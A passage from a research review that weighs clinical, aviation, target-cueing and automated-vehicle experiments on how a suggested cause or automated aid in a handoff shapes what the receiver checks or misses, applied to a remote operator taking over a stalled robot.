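The closest challenge to Meyer and colleagues' result is a Dutch study, *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* (Staal, Speelman and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave medical interns six referral letters from family doctors to an emergency department. Two letters suggested no diagnosis, two a correct one and two a wrong one, and the researchers rotated the letters so that each case appeared in all three forms. Among the 39 interns in the analysis, average accuracy was 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. These differences were well within what chance could produce. The interns' confidence and the time they took did not differ reliably either.

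The suggestions did change how many diagnoses the interns later listed as possible. The interns named 1.85 on average for letters without a suggestion, 1.52 for letters with a correct one and 1.42 for letters with a wrong one. Both correct and wrong suggestions shortened the list, much as they slowed the Basel students' questions, but here the shorter list did not reduce accuracy.

These figures also show how fragile the break-even calculation is. With the averages from all six cases, the break-even reliability is below zero, which would mean that even a suggestion that is always wrong helps, but this result is noise. In one hard case, a twisted ovary that resembled appendicitis, 2 of 12 interns were right without a suggestion, 6 of 12 with the correct one and 2 of 15 with the wrong one. The break-even reliability for that case is 9%, and a low value is expected when few people can solve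 a case alone. But in a case of heart failure, all 12 interns were right without a suggestion and only 11 of 16 with the correct one. The groups are too small to give either case much weight.

Staal and colleagues suggest that their interns resisted the wrong suggestions because inexperienced doctors reason more deliberately. That doesn't fit well with the Basel trial, in which the students were even less experienced and accepted the wrong diagnosis most often. More likely, the Dutch interns resisted because they did not have to search for information, though nobody has tested this directly. The letter gave them all the findings, including those that contradicted the suggestion, whereas the Basel students had to ask about the pain to learn that it spread to the arm. If this explanation is right, the Basel trial is the better guide to remote takeover, because a remote operator also has to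 search, for example by turning the camera to see the strap.

A second null result concerns doctors who took over a patient during an operation. Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, tested 34 doctors in South Africa who had recently passed a diploma in anaesthesia. A written handover described the anaesthetised patient as either previously healthy or having poorly controlled asthma. Two minutes in, his oxygen level began to fall because a plug of mucus had blocked his breathing tube. Asthmatic narrowing of the airways would produce similar signs, so Ferreira and colleagues expected the asthma history to delay the correct diagnosis.

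The median time to diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups. Timing started 120 seconds into the simulation, which ended at 360 seconds, when the patient's heart stopped pumping blood, so 240 seconds appears to be the longest possible time. At least half the doctors in each group apparently ran out of time. The diagnosis times could not show whether the word "asthma" delayed doctors who never reached the right diagnosis. Removing the blocked tube would have saved the patient, but only 13 of the 34 doctors did so, split almost evenly between the groups.

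Some of the other measures differed in the expected direction. Of the 17 doctors in each group, 12 given the neutral handover considered the correct diagnosis, compared with 9 given the asthma history. The asthma group took a median of 144 seconds to try suctioning the tube, compared with 73 seconds in the neutral group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a trial this small could easily miss a real effect or produce a spurious one. Perhaps more important, 8 of the 17 doctors given the neutral handover also named airway narrowing, the tempting explanation, as their leading diagnosis, although nothing in the handover had suggested it.

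The handover in this trial gave a misleading history and left the doctors to draw the conclusion. The stockroom equivalent would be a note that the delivery arrived in the rain. Twelve of the 17 doctors in the asthma group felt afterwards that the scenario had misled them, compared with six in the other group.

*Biased Thinking in the Face of Uncertainty* (Bondevik and Frotvedt, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Bergen, reports a third null result, from a design further removed from a handoff. Its two experiments gave 128 Norwegian medical students written psychiatric cases. In one case the patient had some symptoms of dementia and some of depression, and the order in which students read these varied. The students chose a preliminary diagnosis, then picked follow-up questions that seemed to favour one illness or the other. The experiments found no anchoring on the first symptoms,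 no preference for confirming questions and no unwarranted growth in confidence.

The students were not given a diagnosis. They knew from the start that there were two candidates, and had just read the diagnostic criteria for both. Having two named possibilities may have protected them from anchoring, as it helped the players of Wason's puzzle. Their result is evidence against a strong effect of order alone, which is consistent with the Japanese recordings. Bondevik and Frotvedt describe earlier work on order as mixed. Cunnington and colleagues found in 1997 that people favoured the diagnosis that the first information supported, across ten cases from internal medicine. One team of psychologists found an effect in only one of two cases, and another team could not reproduce that effect.

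The null results rule out the claim that any early hint misleads any clinician. They do much less to undermine the finding that people who must gather their own evidence quickly often accept a wrong diagnosis that someone has stated outright, because none of these three trials recreated that situation.

### Who challenges a wrong diagnosis

*The effects of rudeness, experience, and perspective-taking on challenging premature closure* (2020) used paediatric intensive care simulations to test whether a surgeon's rudeness would discourage doctors from challenging a wrong diagnosis. Every doctor received the wrong diagnosis. The patient was a 14-year-old girl with leukaemia, back from an operation to insert a central line, a tube that carries fluids into a large vein near the heart. She had a new fever and falling blood pressure. According to the script in the paper's supplement, the surgeon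 announced, "She's septic", meaning that an infection was overwhelming her body, and said that the line was fine to use.

He was wrong on both points. The line had moved into the sac around the girl's heart, and fluid building up there was squeezing the heart (cardiac tamponade). Fluid is a normal treatment for sepsis, but giving it through the new line made her worse. A doctor who checked could see the gap between her upper and lower blood pressure narrow, hear her heart sounds grow faint, and request a chest X-ray that showed the line in the wrong place.

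This trial is the closest of these to the leak in version B, because the handoff omitted a physical hazard and even presented its source as safe. But as in version A, the named cause was wrong and the treatment for that cause did harm.

The more experienced doctors were more likely to challenge the diagnosis. After the simulation, 31% of the 16 residents challenged it, compared with 86% of the 14 fellows and 82% of the 11 attendings, the fully qualified senior doctors. The experienced doctors also raised doubts sooner. Rudeness had no clear effect. 55% of doctors challenged a rude surgeon and 71% challenged a neutral one, but with 41 simulations this difference could be due to chance.

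Video reviewers separately noted anything during the simulation that hinted at doubt, such as ordering a heart ultrasound, calling the surgeon back or moving the fluids to another vein. On first viewing, both reviewers agreed that seven of the 41 doctors showed no such sign. So at least one reviewer saw a hint of doubt in the other 34, more than the roughly 26 who challenged the diagnosis afterwards. Some doctors may have guarded against another diagnosis without giving up the one they were handed. An operator could likewise release the grip and check for a strap while still believing that water was the explanation.

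The gap between residents and seniors may not reflect a difference in anchoring. Everyone who treated this patient was told she was septic, so the experiment can't rule out that the residents would have missed the tamponade anyway. They may also have hesitated to contradict a surgeon, a problem an operator doesn't have with a line of text. The Basel trial did include groups that were given no diagnosis, and it found that a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points among students and 30 among physicians. That is better evidence that training protects people, although years since graduation did not predict which physicians avoided the error.

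Knowing the findings that distinguish a disease from its lookalikes may help doctors resist a misleading cue more than years in the job do. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024), in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, first tested 68 Dutch residents on this knowledge for six diseases. A week later, the residents diagnosed six cases of those diseases. Three of each resident's six cases opened with a striking but misleading feature. Residents who had scored higher on the first test were misled by it less often. On the cases without such a feature, higher and lower scorers did equally well.

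Trying harder did not explain the difference. All the residents slowed down and became less confident when a case contained a misleading feature, as if they sensed a problem. But those who knew more spent no longer on these cases than those who knew less, and were no less confident. Mamede and colleagues conclude that success depended mainly on knowing the distinguishing features, and that longer deliberation alone was not enough.

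This is compatible with the Basel trial, in which students who knew more about heart attacks did no better against the wrong diagnosis. Meyer and colleagues had asked the students to list the typical symptoms of a heart attack. Several of those, including chest pain and breathlessness, are also typical of a lung clot, so knowing them does not help anyone choose between the two. The Basel students also had to think of the right question to ask, while the Dutch residents had the case in front of them.

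Older experiments give mixed results on whether experience reduces bias in diagnosis. Bondevik and Frotvedt describe one by Mendel and colleagues, in which 25% of medical students and 13% of psychiatrists showed confirmation bias when seeking information, and those who did were more often wrong. In another, by Parmley, clinicians received new facts a week after making a diagnosis. When the new facts contradicted the diagnosis, they failed to change it in a third of their responses, and years in practice made no significant difference.

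It would help a remote operator to know how a wet box differs from a strapped one, for example that only a wet box should leave water on the robot's fingers. Years of service may not teach her this. Unlike doctors, who often find out what their patients had, an operator who hands back the robot and moves on to the next call may never learn that the briefing was wrong.

### What the receiver takes away

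The wording of a handoff can also make it harder for the receiver to remember facts she will need later. Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, played recorded handoffs to 169 residents and senior medical students. Some recordings used stereotyping, blaming or disbelieving language adapted from real handoffs, and others gave the same clinical information in neutral language. After each recording, listeners answered a question about a key fact, such as what to do if the patient's blood sugar fell below a certain level.

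Overall, listeners answered correctly after 88% of the biased handoffs and 92% of the neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Blame had the clearest effect. When the speaker implied that a patient or parent was at fault, 77% of listeners recalled the key fact, compared with 93% after the neutral version. Language that expressed disbelief produced no such loss. Only 23% of the people the researchers invited took part. The biased wording was also often longer, so listeners may have recalled less because they had more to remember.

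Listeners who wrote down a judgement about the patient as one of their main points recalled the key fact less often (85% against 93%). This was only a correlation, but one possible explanation is that a vivid opinion crowds out an instruction. Software could easily include a judgement in a briefing too, such as "staff stacked the shelf incorrectly", and an operator who remembers that staff were at fault might forget which shelf was affected.

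Receivers can also lose track of how uncertain a diagnosis was. In *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a narrative review, Kshatri (2026) argues that emergency diagnoses are often provisional because doctors have to act before test results arrive. He sees the danger as arising when the ward receives the diagnosis without being told that it is provisional.

Clinicians seem to be much more overconfident in the middle of a patient's work-up than near the end. In a 2025 experiment, 69 clinicians at two academic emergency departments read descriptions of patients at a shift change. For patients in the middle of their work-up, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 33% of the time and their average confidence was 49%. For patients near the end, accuracy was 60% and confidence 64%. Senior doctors showed the same pattern as trainees. Describing each test instead of making a general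 statement about the results made no difference. A robot that calls for help after one failed lift is at a very early stage of investigation, because that lift is its only test.

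## Experiments on computer suggestions and highlighted targets

We can't learn much from the clinical trials about version B of the failed lift, in which a worker is crouching behind the robot. Aviation psychologists have studied situations closer to it. In their experiments, a computer helps someone watch instruments, plan a route or find an object, and occasionally something important happens that the computer does not report. The experimenters can compare how often people notice it with and without the computer's help.

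### What people miss when the aid is silent

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. If the student didn't respond, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked too late would see nothing wrong.

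Half the students also had an automated aid, a panel that announced events and displayed how to respond. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events in the eight flights, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and displayed a wrong instruction for another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
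| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Missed events among the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | no instructions |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row is the best laboratory evidence so far for the harm in version B. Both groups had the same gauges, and students without the aid noticed almost all six events. Students with the aid missed two in five, even though the experimenters counted any response, right or wrong, as noticing the event.

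The aid did some of the students' watching for them, which gave them a chance to concentrate on the joystick, but they tracked no better than the other group and rated the work as equally difficult. It's not clear that they used the spare attention for anything. This weakens one argument for briefings, that an operator who saves time on the diagnosis can use it to look around the room.

Their reliance on the aid was still partly reasonable, because a hazard is less likely when a good detector gives no warning. Suppose again that a worker is behind the robot in 20 of every 1,000 stops, and that the robot's sensors would detect 94% of such workers and never give a false alarm. The operator would get a warning in about 19 stops. A worker would be present in about one of the other 981, so the risk without a warning would be roughly one in 800 instead of 2%, and an operator with many calls waiting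 could justify not looking.

But if the robot has no sensor facing backwards, it will never warn of a worker there, and the risk without a warning is still 2%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the operator has to know which parts of the room the sensors cover to judge how much the absence of a warning should reassure her. If the system often gives good warnings about forklifts in front, she may assume that it would also have warned her about a person behind.

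### Following an instruction that the instruments contradict

The wrong instructions resemble version A. The aid might indicate that a gauge had entered its red zone when the gauge, a few centimetres away on the same screen, was in its normal range. Students followed about two-thirds of these instructions. Of the students with the aid, only one followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

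On average, they estimated that the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They knew it could make mistakes, but this did not get them to check the gauge in front of them.

Professional pilots have made a similar error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's warning system displayed a false engine fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running without other signs of one. The magazine also mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared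 with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft.

The questionnaire results are a reason for caution when assessing remote operators. An operator may know that "box surface probably wet" is only a guess, and explain in a training exercise that she would look for other causes first, but this is weak evidence of what she will do on a live call.

Holding people responsible for their decisions may do little to change this. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of highly automated aircraft flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Trying to make the pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

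A student who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, may have looked and decided that the computer knew better, or may have looked without taking in the reading. The totals don't show which of these happened. In the stockroom, an operator who never turns the camera towards the strap needs a reason to turn it, while one who sees the strap and discounts it needs a reason to trust what she sees over the text.

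Experiments like these also don't show whether people defer more to software than to a colleague. Skitka's figures aren't comparable with those from the Basel trial because watching gauges is too different from questioning a patient.

### Whether the aid was worth having

Overall, the students with the aid gave about five more correct responses per 100 events. They gave 11.2 more on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and 6.2 fewer on the other 12.

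Each correct announcement added about 0.13 correct responses on average, and each failure removed about 0.52. Four correct announcements would offset one failure, so the aid would break even if it were right about 80% of the time. That is well below the break-even figure for the Basel students, because students watching only the gauges in this experiment got almost a fifth of the ordinary events wrong, which left the aid more room to help.

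However, this benefit assumes that all errors are equally serious. If each error on the 12 difficult events had been about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one, the aid would have given no advantage. For a remote operator, the ratio could be far higher, since an ordinary error might be a second failed lift and the more serious one might be a collision with a worker.

The estimate also assumes that people would rely just as heavily on a less accurate aid. They would probably rely on it less, and experiments with highlighted targets give some evidence of this.

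### A warning, a second person and the word "Verify"

Skitka's second experiment tested several ways to reduce these errors. This time 144 students flew the simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student controlled the aircraft while the other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

All the students had the aid. The experimenters told some that they could check its instructions against the gauges, and others that they must. They taught another group about omission and commission errors by name, how each arises, and how to prevent it. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared beside every instruction.

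Only the training about the two errors made a difference, and only to commission errors. Students with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 among those who were ordered to check and 3.84 among those who knew only that they could. Neither a partner nor the word "Verify" had a significant effect.

No measure significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Even training failed to do so, although the experimenters had explicitly taught those students to keep watching the gauges when the aid displayed nothing. The training made them more sceptical of what the aid displayed without making them better at noticing what it left out. That fits the view that the harms in versions A and B need different remedies, although with 96 crews divided among so many conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

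The word "Verify" was unlikely to reduce omissions in any case, because it appeared only beside an instruction, and omission errors happen when there is no instruction. A briefing that ends with "please confirm before acting" has the same weakness. It prompts the operator to confirm that the box is wet, which is true in version B.

### A suggested route for airline pilots

A simulator task with gauges involves no diagnosis or planning, and the students had no professional experience. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a task closer to an operator's decision. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each heard a short description of a flight that had run into bad weather, looked at maps and forecasts, and decided where the aircraft should go.

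Ten pilots used each of three versions of the planning software. In the first, pilots sketched their own routes on a map and the computer calculated fuel and arrival time. In the second, they could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they chose, such as no more than light turbulence. The third had all these tools, but the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened. Motional's remote agents, who receive a proposed plan from a stopped car, are in much the same position as the pilots who used the third version.

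Each pilot worked through four cases.

| Choice | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Suggestion at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: went north, the more efficient direction | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Case 3: took the eastern route, which was poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 4: went north, one of several reasonable choices | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

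Layton and colleagues chose the third case because the computer's suggestion was bad. Thunderstorms lay across the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, some with tops 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The computer suggested going east, between two severe storms that could easily have merged, because it treated the forecast as certain and the forecast showed a gap there.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account of the same experiment for NASA by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. With groups of ten, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about three times in ten. The third case is therefore better evidence of how pilots came to accept a bad suggestion than of how often they do.

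The pilots talked aloud as they worked, and the experimenters recorded which displays they opened. Of the ten pilots who saw the suggestion immediately, nine worked out routes in more than one direction rather than simply accepting it, compared with five of the ten who only sketched. All 30 pilots opened the weather radar.

Several pilots who took the poor route did work out the western route, but rejected it when they found moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes in its last third. They then fell back on the computer's suggested route without considering how uncertain the forecast around it was. One of them said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

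Their comparison was biased against the western route. The computer had searched for a path with no forecast turbulence or rain, so its suggestion was bound to look good when a pilot checked forecast turbulence. To find its weakness, a pilot had to check something the search had left out, such as what would happen if the storms moved. An operator who checks a proposed retry against the force readings that produced it makes the same mistake.

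The first case shows how having to make a plan can direct someone's attention. Every pilot went north of a storm. Pilots who sketched the route had to choose each leg, and at one point they had to zoom in on a map where the shorter path visibly passed close to the storm. Those who saw this map began to talk about the storm moving further north, and six of the ten chose a wider detour. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at its suggestion on a map of the whole country and judged it acceptable.

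Layton and colleagues regard "overreliance" as a shallow explanation for this. Sketching put the relevant picture in front of the pilots when they had to choose, so those who sketched were not necessarily more suspicious of the computer. In version B, the worker is on the floor behind the robot. An operator who must draw the robot's path backwards out of the aisle will probably need to look there, while one who presses "approve" on a path the software has drawn can do so from the front camera.

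The researchers had not foreseen this effect in the first case. They had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but did not realise that this applied to that storm, and admitted they had made the same oversight as their subjects. A company that tries to list in advance which briefings will mislead its operators could easily miss some in the same way.

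Planning without suggestions also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the sketching pilots went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. In the third case, one sketching pilot went all the way round the storms to the east and burned 24% more fuel than necessary. The only sketching pilot to choose the poor eastern route picked one leg at a time, without comparing the two directions as a whole. Making people plan the route themselves therefore changed what they overlooked. In these cases, it removed some of the more dangerous oversights but introduced some that made routes less efficient.

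### When a cue points at something else

In version B, the operator has the right answer but misses something more important nearby. Experiments on target cueing reproduce this almost exactly. A participant searches a cluttered scene for an object while a headset or screen marks it with a cue, such as an arrow or a box. The scene may also contain a more important object with no cue.

Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. This effect, called attentional tunnelling, occurred although the cue correctly pointed at a real target. When an unexpected target appeared together with a cued object, people detected it more often if the cues were only partly reliable.

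Later studies support the benefits of cueing more firmly than they support this cost. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 people looked for an object among 48 in a room, either unaided or with one of several headset cues that were sometimes wrong. Warden then ran three increasingly realistic experiments for her 2024 dissertation. Participants searched a wide picture on a desktop screen in the first, a larger scene through an augmented-reality headset in the second, and a virtual environment that they had to move through in the third. They looked for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected, higher-priority target, which was never cued.

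Cues made the search much faster in all three experiments, by roughly one standard deviation, and also reduced errors. Combining a cue for the general direction with one that marked the exact spot worked even better. The extra benefit was greatest with the headset, whose narrow field of view often left the target out of sight. A remote operator has a similarly narrow view of the stockroom, so a marker that shows her which way to turn could be especially helpful.

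Errors were 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations higher when the cue pointed at the wrong object than when it pointed at the right one, which Warden interprets as automation bias. Some of that difference would exist without any bias, because a correct cue makes the task easier than it is with no cue. A stricter test would compare wrong cues with no cues. Participants in the virtual environment also took longer when the cues were unreliable, which suggests that some of them noticed a problem and kept looking.

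Even so, wrong cues did more harm than the short delay that the simple search model predicts for someone who notices that the cue is wrong. Warden's participants often finished with the wrong answer, so many of them can't have noticed. Wrong pairs of cues were slightly worse, leading to between 1 and 9 percentage points more errors than a wrong single cue across the three experiments. A briefing that both names the wet box and outlines it brightly might cause a similar increase in errors when water is not the cause.

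In every experiment, people missed the high-priority target, which stands in for the undetected hazard, slightly more often when the routine target had a cue than when it did not, but the difference was never statistically significant. Warden then pooled about 120 participants, and the difference was still not significant (*p* = 0.14). Her 95% confidence interval runs from 1 percentage point fewer misses with a cue to 10 points more.

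That interval is consistent with both no effect and an effect large enough to matter to a safety manager. In the earlier example, 1,000 takeovers included 20 hazards that an operator could find only by looking around. If the miss rate rose by ten percentage points, operators would miss two more of those hazards. A rise of about 4.5 points, the middle of the interval, would mean about one more.

Yeh's clearer result and Warden's weak one may not conflict. Warden's participants knew that a high-priority target might appear and what to do if it did. Having a second thing to look for probably protected them, as it helped the players of Wason's number puzzle. Some of her cues were also sometimes wrong, and Yeh's experiment suggests that unreliable cues cause less tunnelling. Either explanation could account for the difference, but establishing one would take a direct comparison.

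If the first explanation is right, operators are in more danger from some hazards than from others. A company can tell its staff to look for people near the robot on every call, which would put them in the position of Warden's participants. A leaking container is harder to put on a list, because so many other things of that kind might go wrong in a stockroom.

### The price of a more reliable cue

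Yeh found that people missed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were more reliable. A cue that is always right gives people no reason to look elsewhere, which matters for anyone who plans to solve these problems by improving the software.

A result from Skitka's first experiment points the same way. Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors of both kinds. (One sentence in the report states the opposite, but the correlation table and the rest of the text agree on this.) Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors. These are only correlations, and cause and effect could be reversed. A student who keeps checking the gauges will catch more of the aid's mistakes and so rate it lower. Yeh's result is better evidence because it comes from comparing cues that differed in actual reliability.

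Suppose a company improves its briefings so that the named cause is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 takeovers instead of 200. Operators notice the improvement and look round on only 40% of takeovers, down from 60%. With 20 hazards to find, they now miss 12 instead of 8. The change prevents 180 wrong causes but adds four missed hazards, so it does net harm only if missing a hazard is more than 45 times as bad as receiving a wrong cause. That is probably not the case for a box of crisps and a small, slow robot, but it might well be for a heavy robot in an aisle with people, since many wrong causes lead to nothing worse than another failed attempt.

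The invented figures could easily be too pessimistic, and it would be perverse to make briefings wrong on purpose to keep people alert. But a company that measures only how often its briefings are right would record this change as a pure success, because that measure doesn't count the four extra misses.

### People who were already at the controls

These experiments did not involve a transfer of control. Skitka's students had watched their gauges since the start of each flight, so they knew what normal looked like and could notice a change. An operator who connects to a stopped robot has no earlier picture to compare with the present one, so she may miss more than the students did. If a container tipped over in the last two minutes, for example, she sees it on its side but does not see that it has moved.

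The students, however, had to keep a joystick moving the whole time, and each gauge event lasted ten seconds at most. A stopped robot usually stays stopped, and a leak will still be there in half a minute, so an operator who takes the time to look could do considerably better than students who were trying to fly at the same time.

Layton and colleagues' pilots came closest to the situation of a remote takeover. They began each case with no background beyond a few sentences of explanation, some displays and, in one group, a ready-made plan. But the aircraft was imaginary and the task ended when they announced a route, so they did not have to take control of an aircraft, work out how it responded, or deal with what happened next.

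The aids in these experiments also gave hardly any reasons for their advice. They displayed an instruction, a line on a map or an arrow. A briefing such as "Grip slipped; box surface probably wet" includes an explanation, which might make the advice more persuasive but also gives the operator something to check, such as whether the robot's fingers are wet. Operators who check might follow wrong briefings less often than Skitka's students followed wrong instructions.

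## Experiments on people taking over robots and automated vehicles

Researchers have tested briefings that do give a reason, on people helping a stopped robot or preparing to drive an automated car. These experiments can reveal anchoring only if some of the briefings are wrong. If all of them are correct, a person who believes the briefing without looking will score as well as one who checks it, and will probably be faster. Such an experiment can still measure the benefit of naming a cause. Similarly, an experiment can show the harm in version B of the failed lift only if the scene contains a danger that the briefing leaves out.

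### Robots that gave correct explanations

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, simulated a robot carrying objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They created 30 failures by combining five objects with six causes, such as the object being hidden or too far away. The 70 participants, recruited online, first saw six failures without explanation and tried to name the cause and the remedy. They then saw twelve more, either with no explanation or with one of four types. The shortest was "Robot could not find the object." The others added the reason, the last step the robot had completed, or both.

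Participants who were told why an action had failed improved more at identifying causes than those who got no explanation (*p* = 0.001) or were told only which action had failed (*p* = 0.014). This is hardly surprising, since the explanation contained the answer. Identifying the remedy is a better test, because participants had to work it out from the cause. Those who were told the cause also improved more on this than those who got no explanation (*p* = 0.007).

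Das and colleagues excluded ten people who had got everything right in the first part, so the results describe only people who had room to improve. Each failure had one cause and one remedy. The kitchen contained no separate hazard comparable to the worker behind the robot, so participants lost nothing by ignoring the rest of the scene.

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had 55 people fill a shelf alongside a real robot, which failed on nine of 16 household objects. In the low-explanation group, the robot said it couldn't carry an object and asked the person to do it. In the medium group, it also gave the cause, for example that the object was too heavy for its arm. In the high group, it added the last step it had completed and made a more specific request.

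When the robot first failed to carry something, 9 of 11 people in the low group solved the problem, compared with 6 of 11 in the medium group and 32 of 33 in the high group. Khanna and colleagues conclude that more explanation does not automatically improve performance. That may be true, but the medium group's lower success rate is weak evidence for it, because with groups of 11, a gap at least as large as the one between low and medium would arise by chance about a third of the time.

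The benefit of an explanation depended more clearly on the kind of failure. When the robot couldn't pick something up, everyone in the low and high groups handed it over. When it couldn't reach the right shelf, only 2 of 11 people in the low group put the object where it belonged, compared with 20 of 33 in the high group. Khanna and colleagues suggest that some people put it on the upper shelf because they didn't realise that the lower one was the goal. If so, a plain instruction to use the lower shelf might have worked as well as a diagnosis. None of the explanations was deliberately false.

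### Drivers warned before a takeover

Drivers of automated cars and remote operators both have to grasp an unfamiliar scene quickly, though only the drivers have a windscreen and mirrors. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021) had 23 people play a number game on a tablet in a driving simulator while the car drove towards roadworks. Fifteen seconds before the roadworks, a beep signalled them to take over. Each person experienced four versions: the beep alone, a general notice 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation just after the beep, and an explanation 15 seconds before it. One explanation described a red car that had been changing lanes erratically and included the sentence "The driver may be ill or drunk."

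Thirteen of the 23 participants liked the early explanation best, and 16 ranked the beep alone last. But the early notice without an explanation was almost as popular, with an average rank of 1.87 compared with 1.70, so people may have valued the extra time more than the explanation. One person preferred the notice without an explanation because it let them form their own idea of the situation. The explanation just after the beep came third. One driver had understood from the beep that it was time to take over, "but then I forgot because the explanation distracted me."

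The version that ranked third is the most similar to the stockroom case, because a robot can't usually give 15 seconds' warning of a failed lift. However, Wiehr and colleagues gave only correct explanations, and they reported preferences, workload and trust, but not driving errors or missed hazards.

Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, scored what people noticed beyond the request itself. They showed 225 people a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks. Eleven seconds before the end, the car asked viewers in eight of the nine groups to take over. The request varied between groups in how much information it showed and whether it included a spoken message. The ninth group, of 25 people, saw no request. Afterwards, everyone answered four questions about the scene: how many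 people were on the construction site, what the speed limit was, whether the car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle ahead was.

| What viewers received | Average correct answers out of 4: picture only / with speech | Agreement that the car "showed me all relevant information" (1–5): picture only / with speech |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 1.72 | 2.72 |
| Request only | 1.16 / 1.12 | 3.76 / 3.88 |
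| Request and reason | 1.16 / 1.20 | 4.16 / 3.88 |
| Distances, nearby vehicles and speed limit | 1.72 / 1.40 | 3.96 / 3.88 |
| The same kind of detail, with signs highlighted in the scene | 1.72 / 1.84 | 3.76 / 4.12 |

Only 37 of the 225 viewers (16%) gave the right number of people on the site, and the groups did not differ reliably. Highlighting the traffic signs did not noticeably help or hinder viewers in counting the workers. The display did make a large difference to whether viewers knew the speed limit. In one group whose display included the limit, 16 of 25 people knew it, compared with 2 of 25 in the group that saw the request and the reason without speech.

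That second group also agreed most strongly that the car had shown them everything relevant. Its average of 4.16 was not reliably higher than those of the other groups that saw a request, but the combination is worrying. Giving the reason for a takeover may make a briefing feel complete, much as mechanics treated a fault tree with missing branches as complete.

Viewers who saw no request answered more questions correctly than those who saw only a request or a request with a reason. A short message might have drawn attention away from the scene, but no difference between individual groups was large enough to rule out chance. Viewers who miscounted the workers may also still have seen them. Nobody had to steer, and a driver about to enter the roadworks would have had a stronger reason to look for people.

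Colley and colleagues also reviewed 32 display designs published between 2010 and 2020. Only eight gave drivers more than a takeover request and, in some cases, the reason for it. The reviewers found almost no designs that linked the presentation to how well drivers understood the scene. In one experiment they mention, by Walch and colleagues, adding the alert "Fog" made drivers take over more slowly but feel more comfortable.

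### Remote operators who stepped in more without an alert

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) come closest to testing a misleading briefing, although they didn't set out to. They had 24 people watch simulated fleets of three to nine automated vehicles and call for help when one got stuck. Each vehicle appeared as a video with a timer showing how long it had been stationary, a message such as "Stopped In Congestion", and a coloured border. After ten seconds without movement, the border normally turned amber, which the instructions defined as a stop that the vehicle estimated was probably temporary.

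In some of the last events, the border didn't change, so people got no amber alert. They intervened more often in these events, both with vehicles that were meant to need help (*p* = .004) and with vehicles that needed none (*p* = .002). Bogg and Birrell had expected people to overlook more stuck vehicles without the alert.

Bogg and Birrell mainly interpret this as reassurance. A stationary car makes people want to act, and people intervened more often the longer the cars stood still (*r* = .83). The amber alert showed them that the vehicle had registered the stop, so they were more willing to wait. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. An alert that prevents these interventions leaves operators more time for vehicles that are really stuck.

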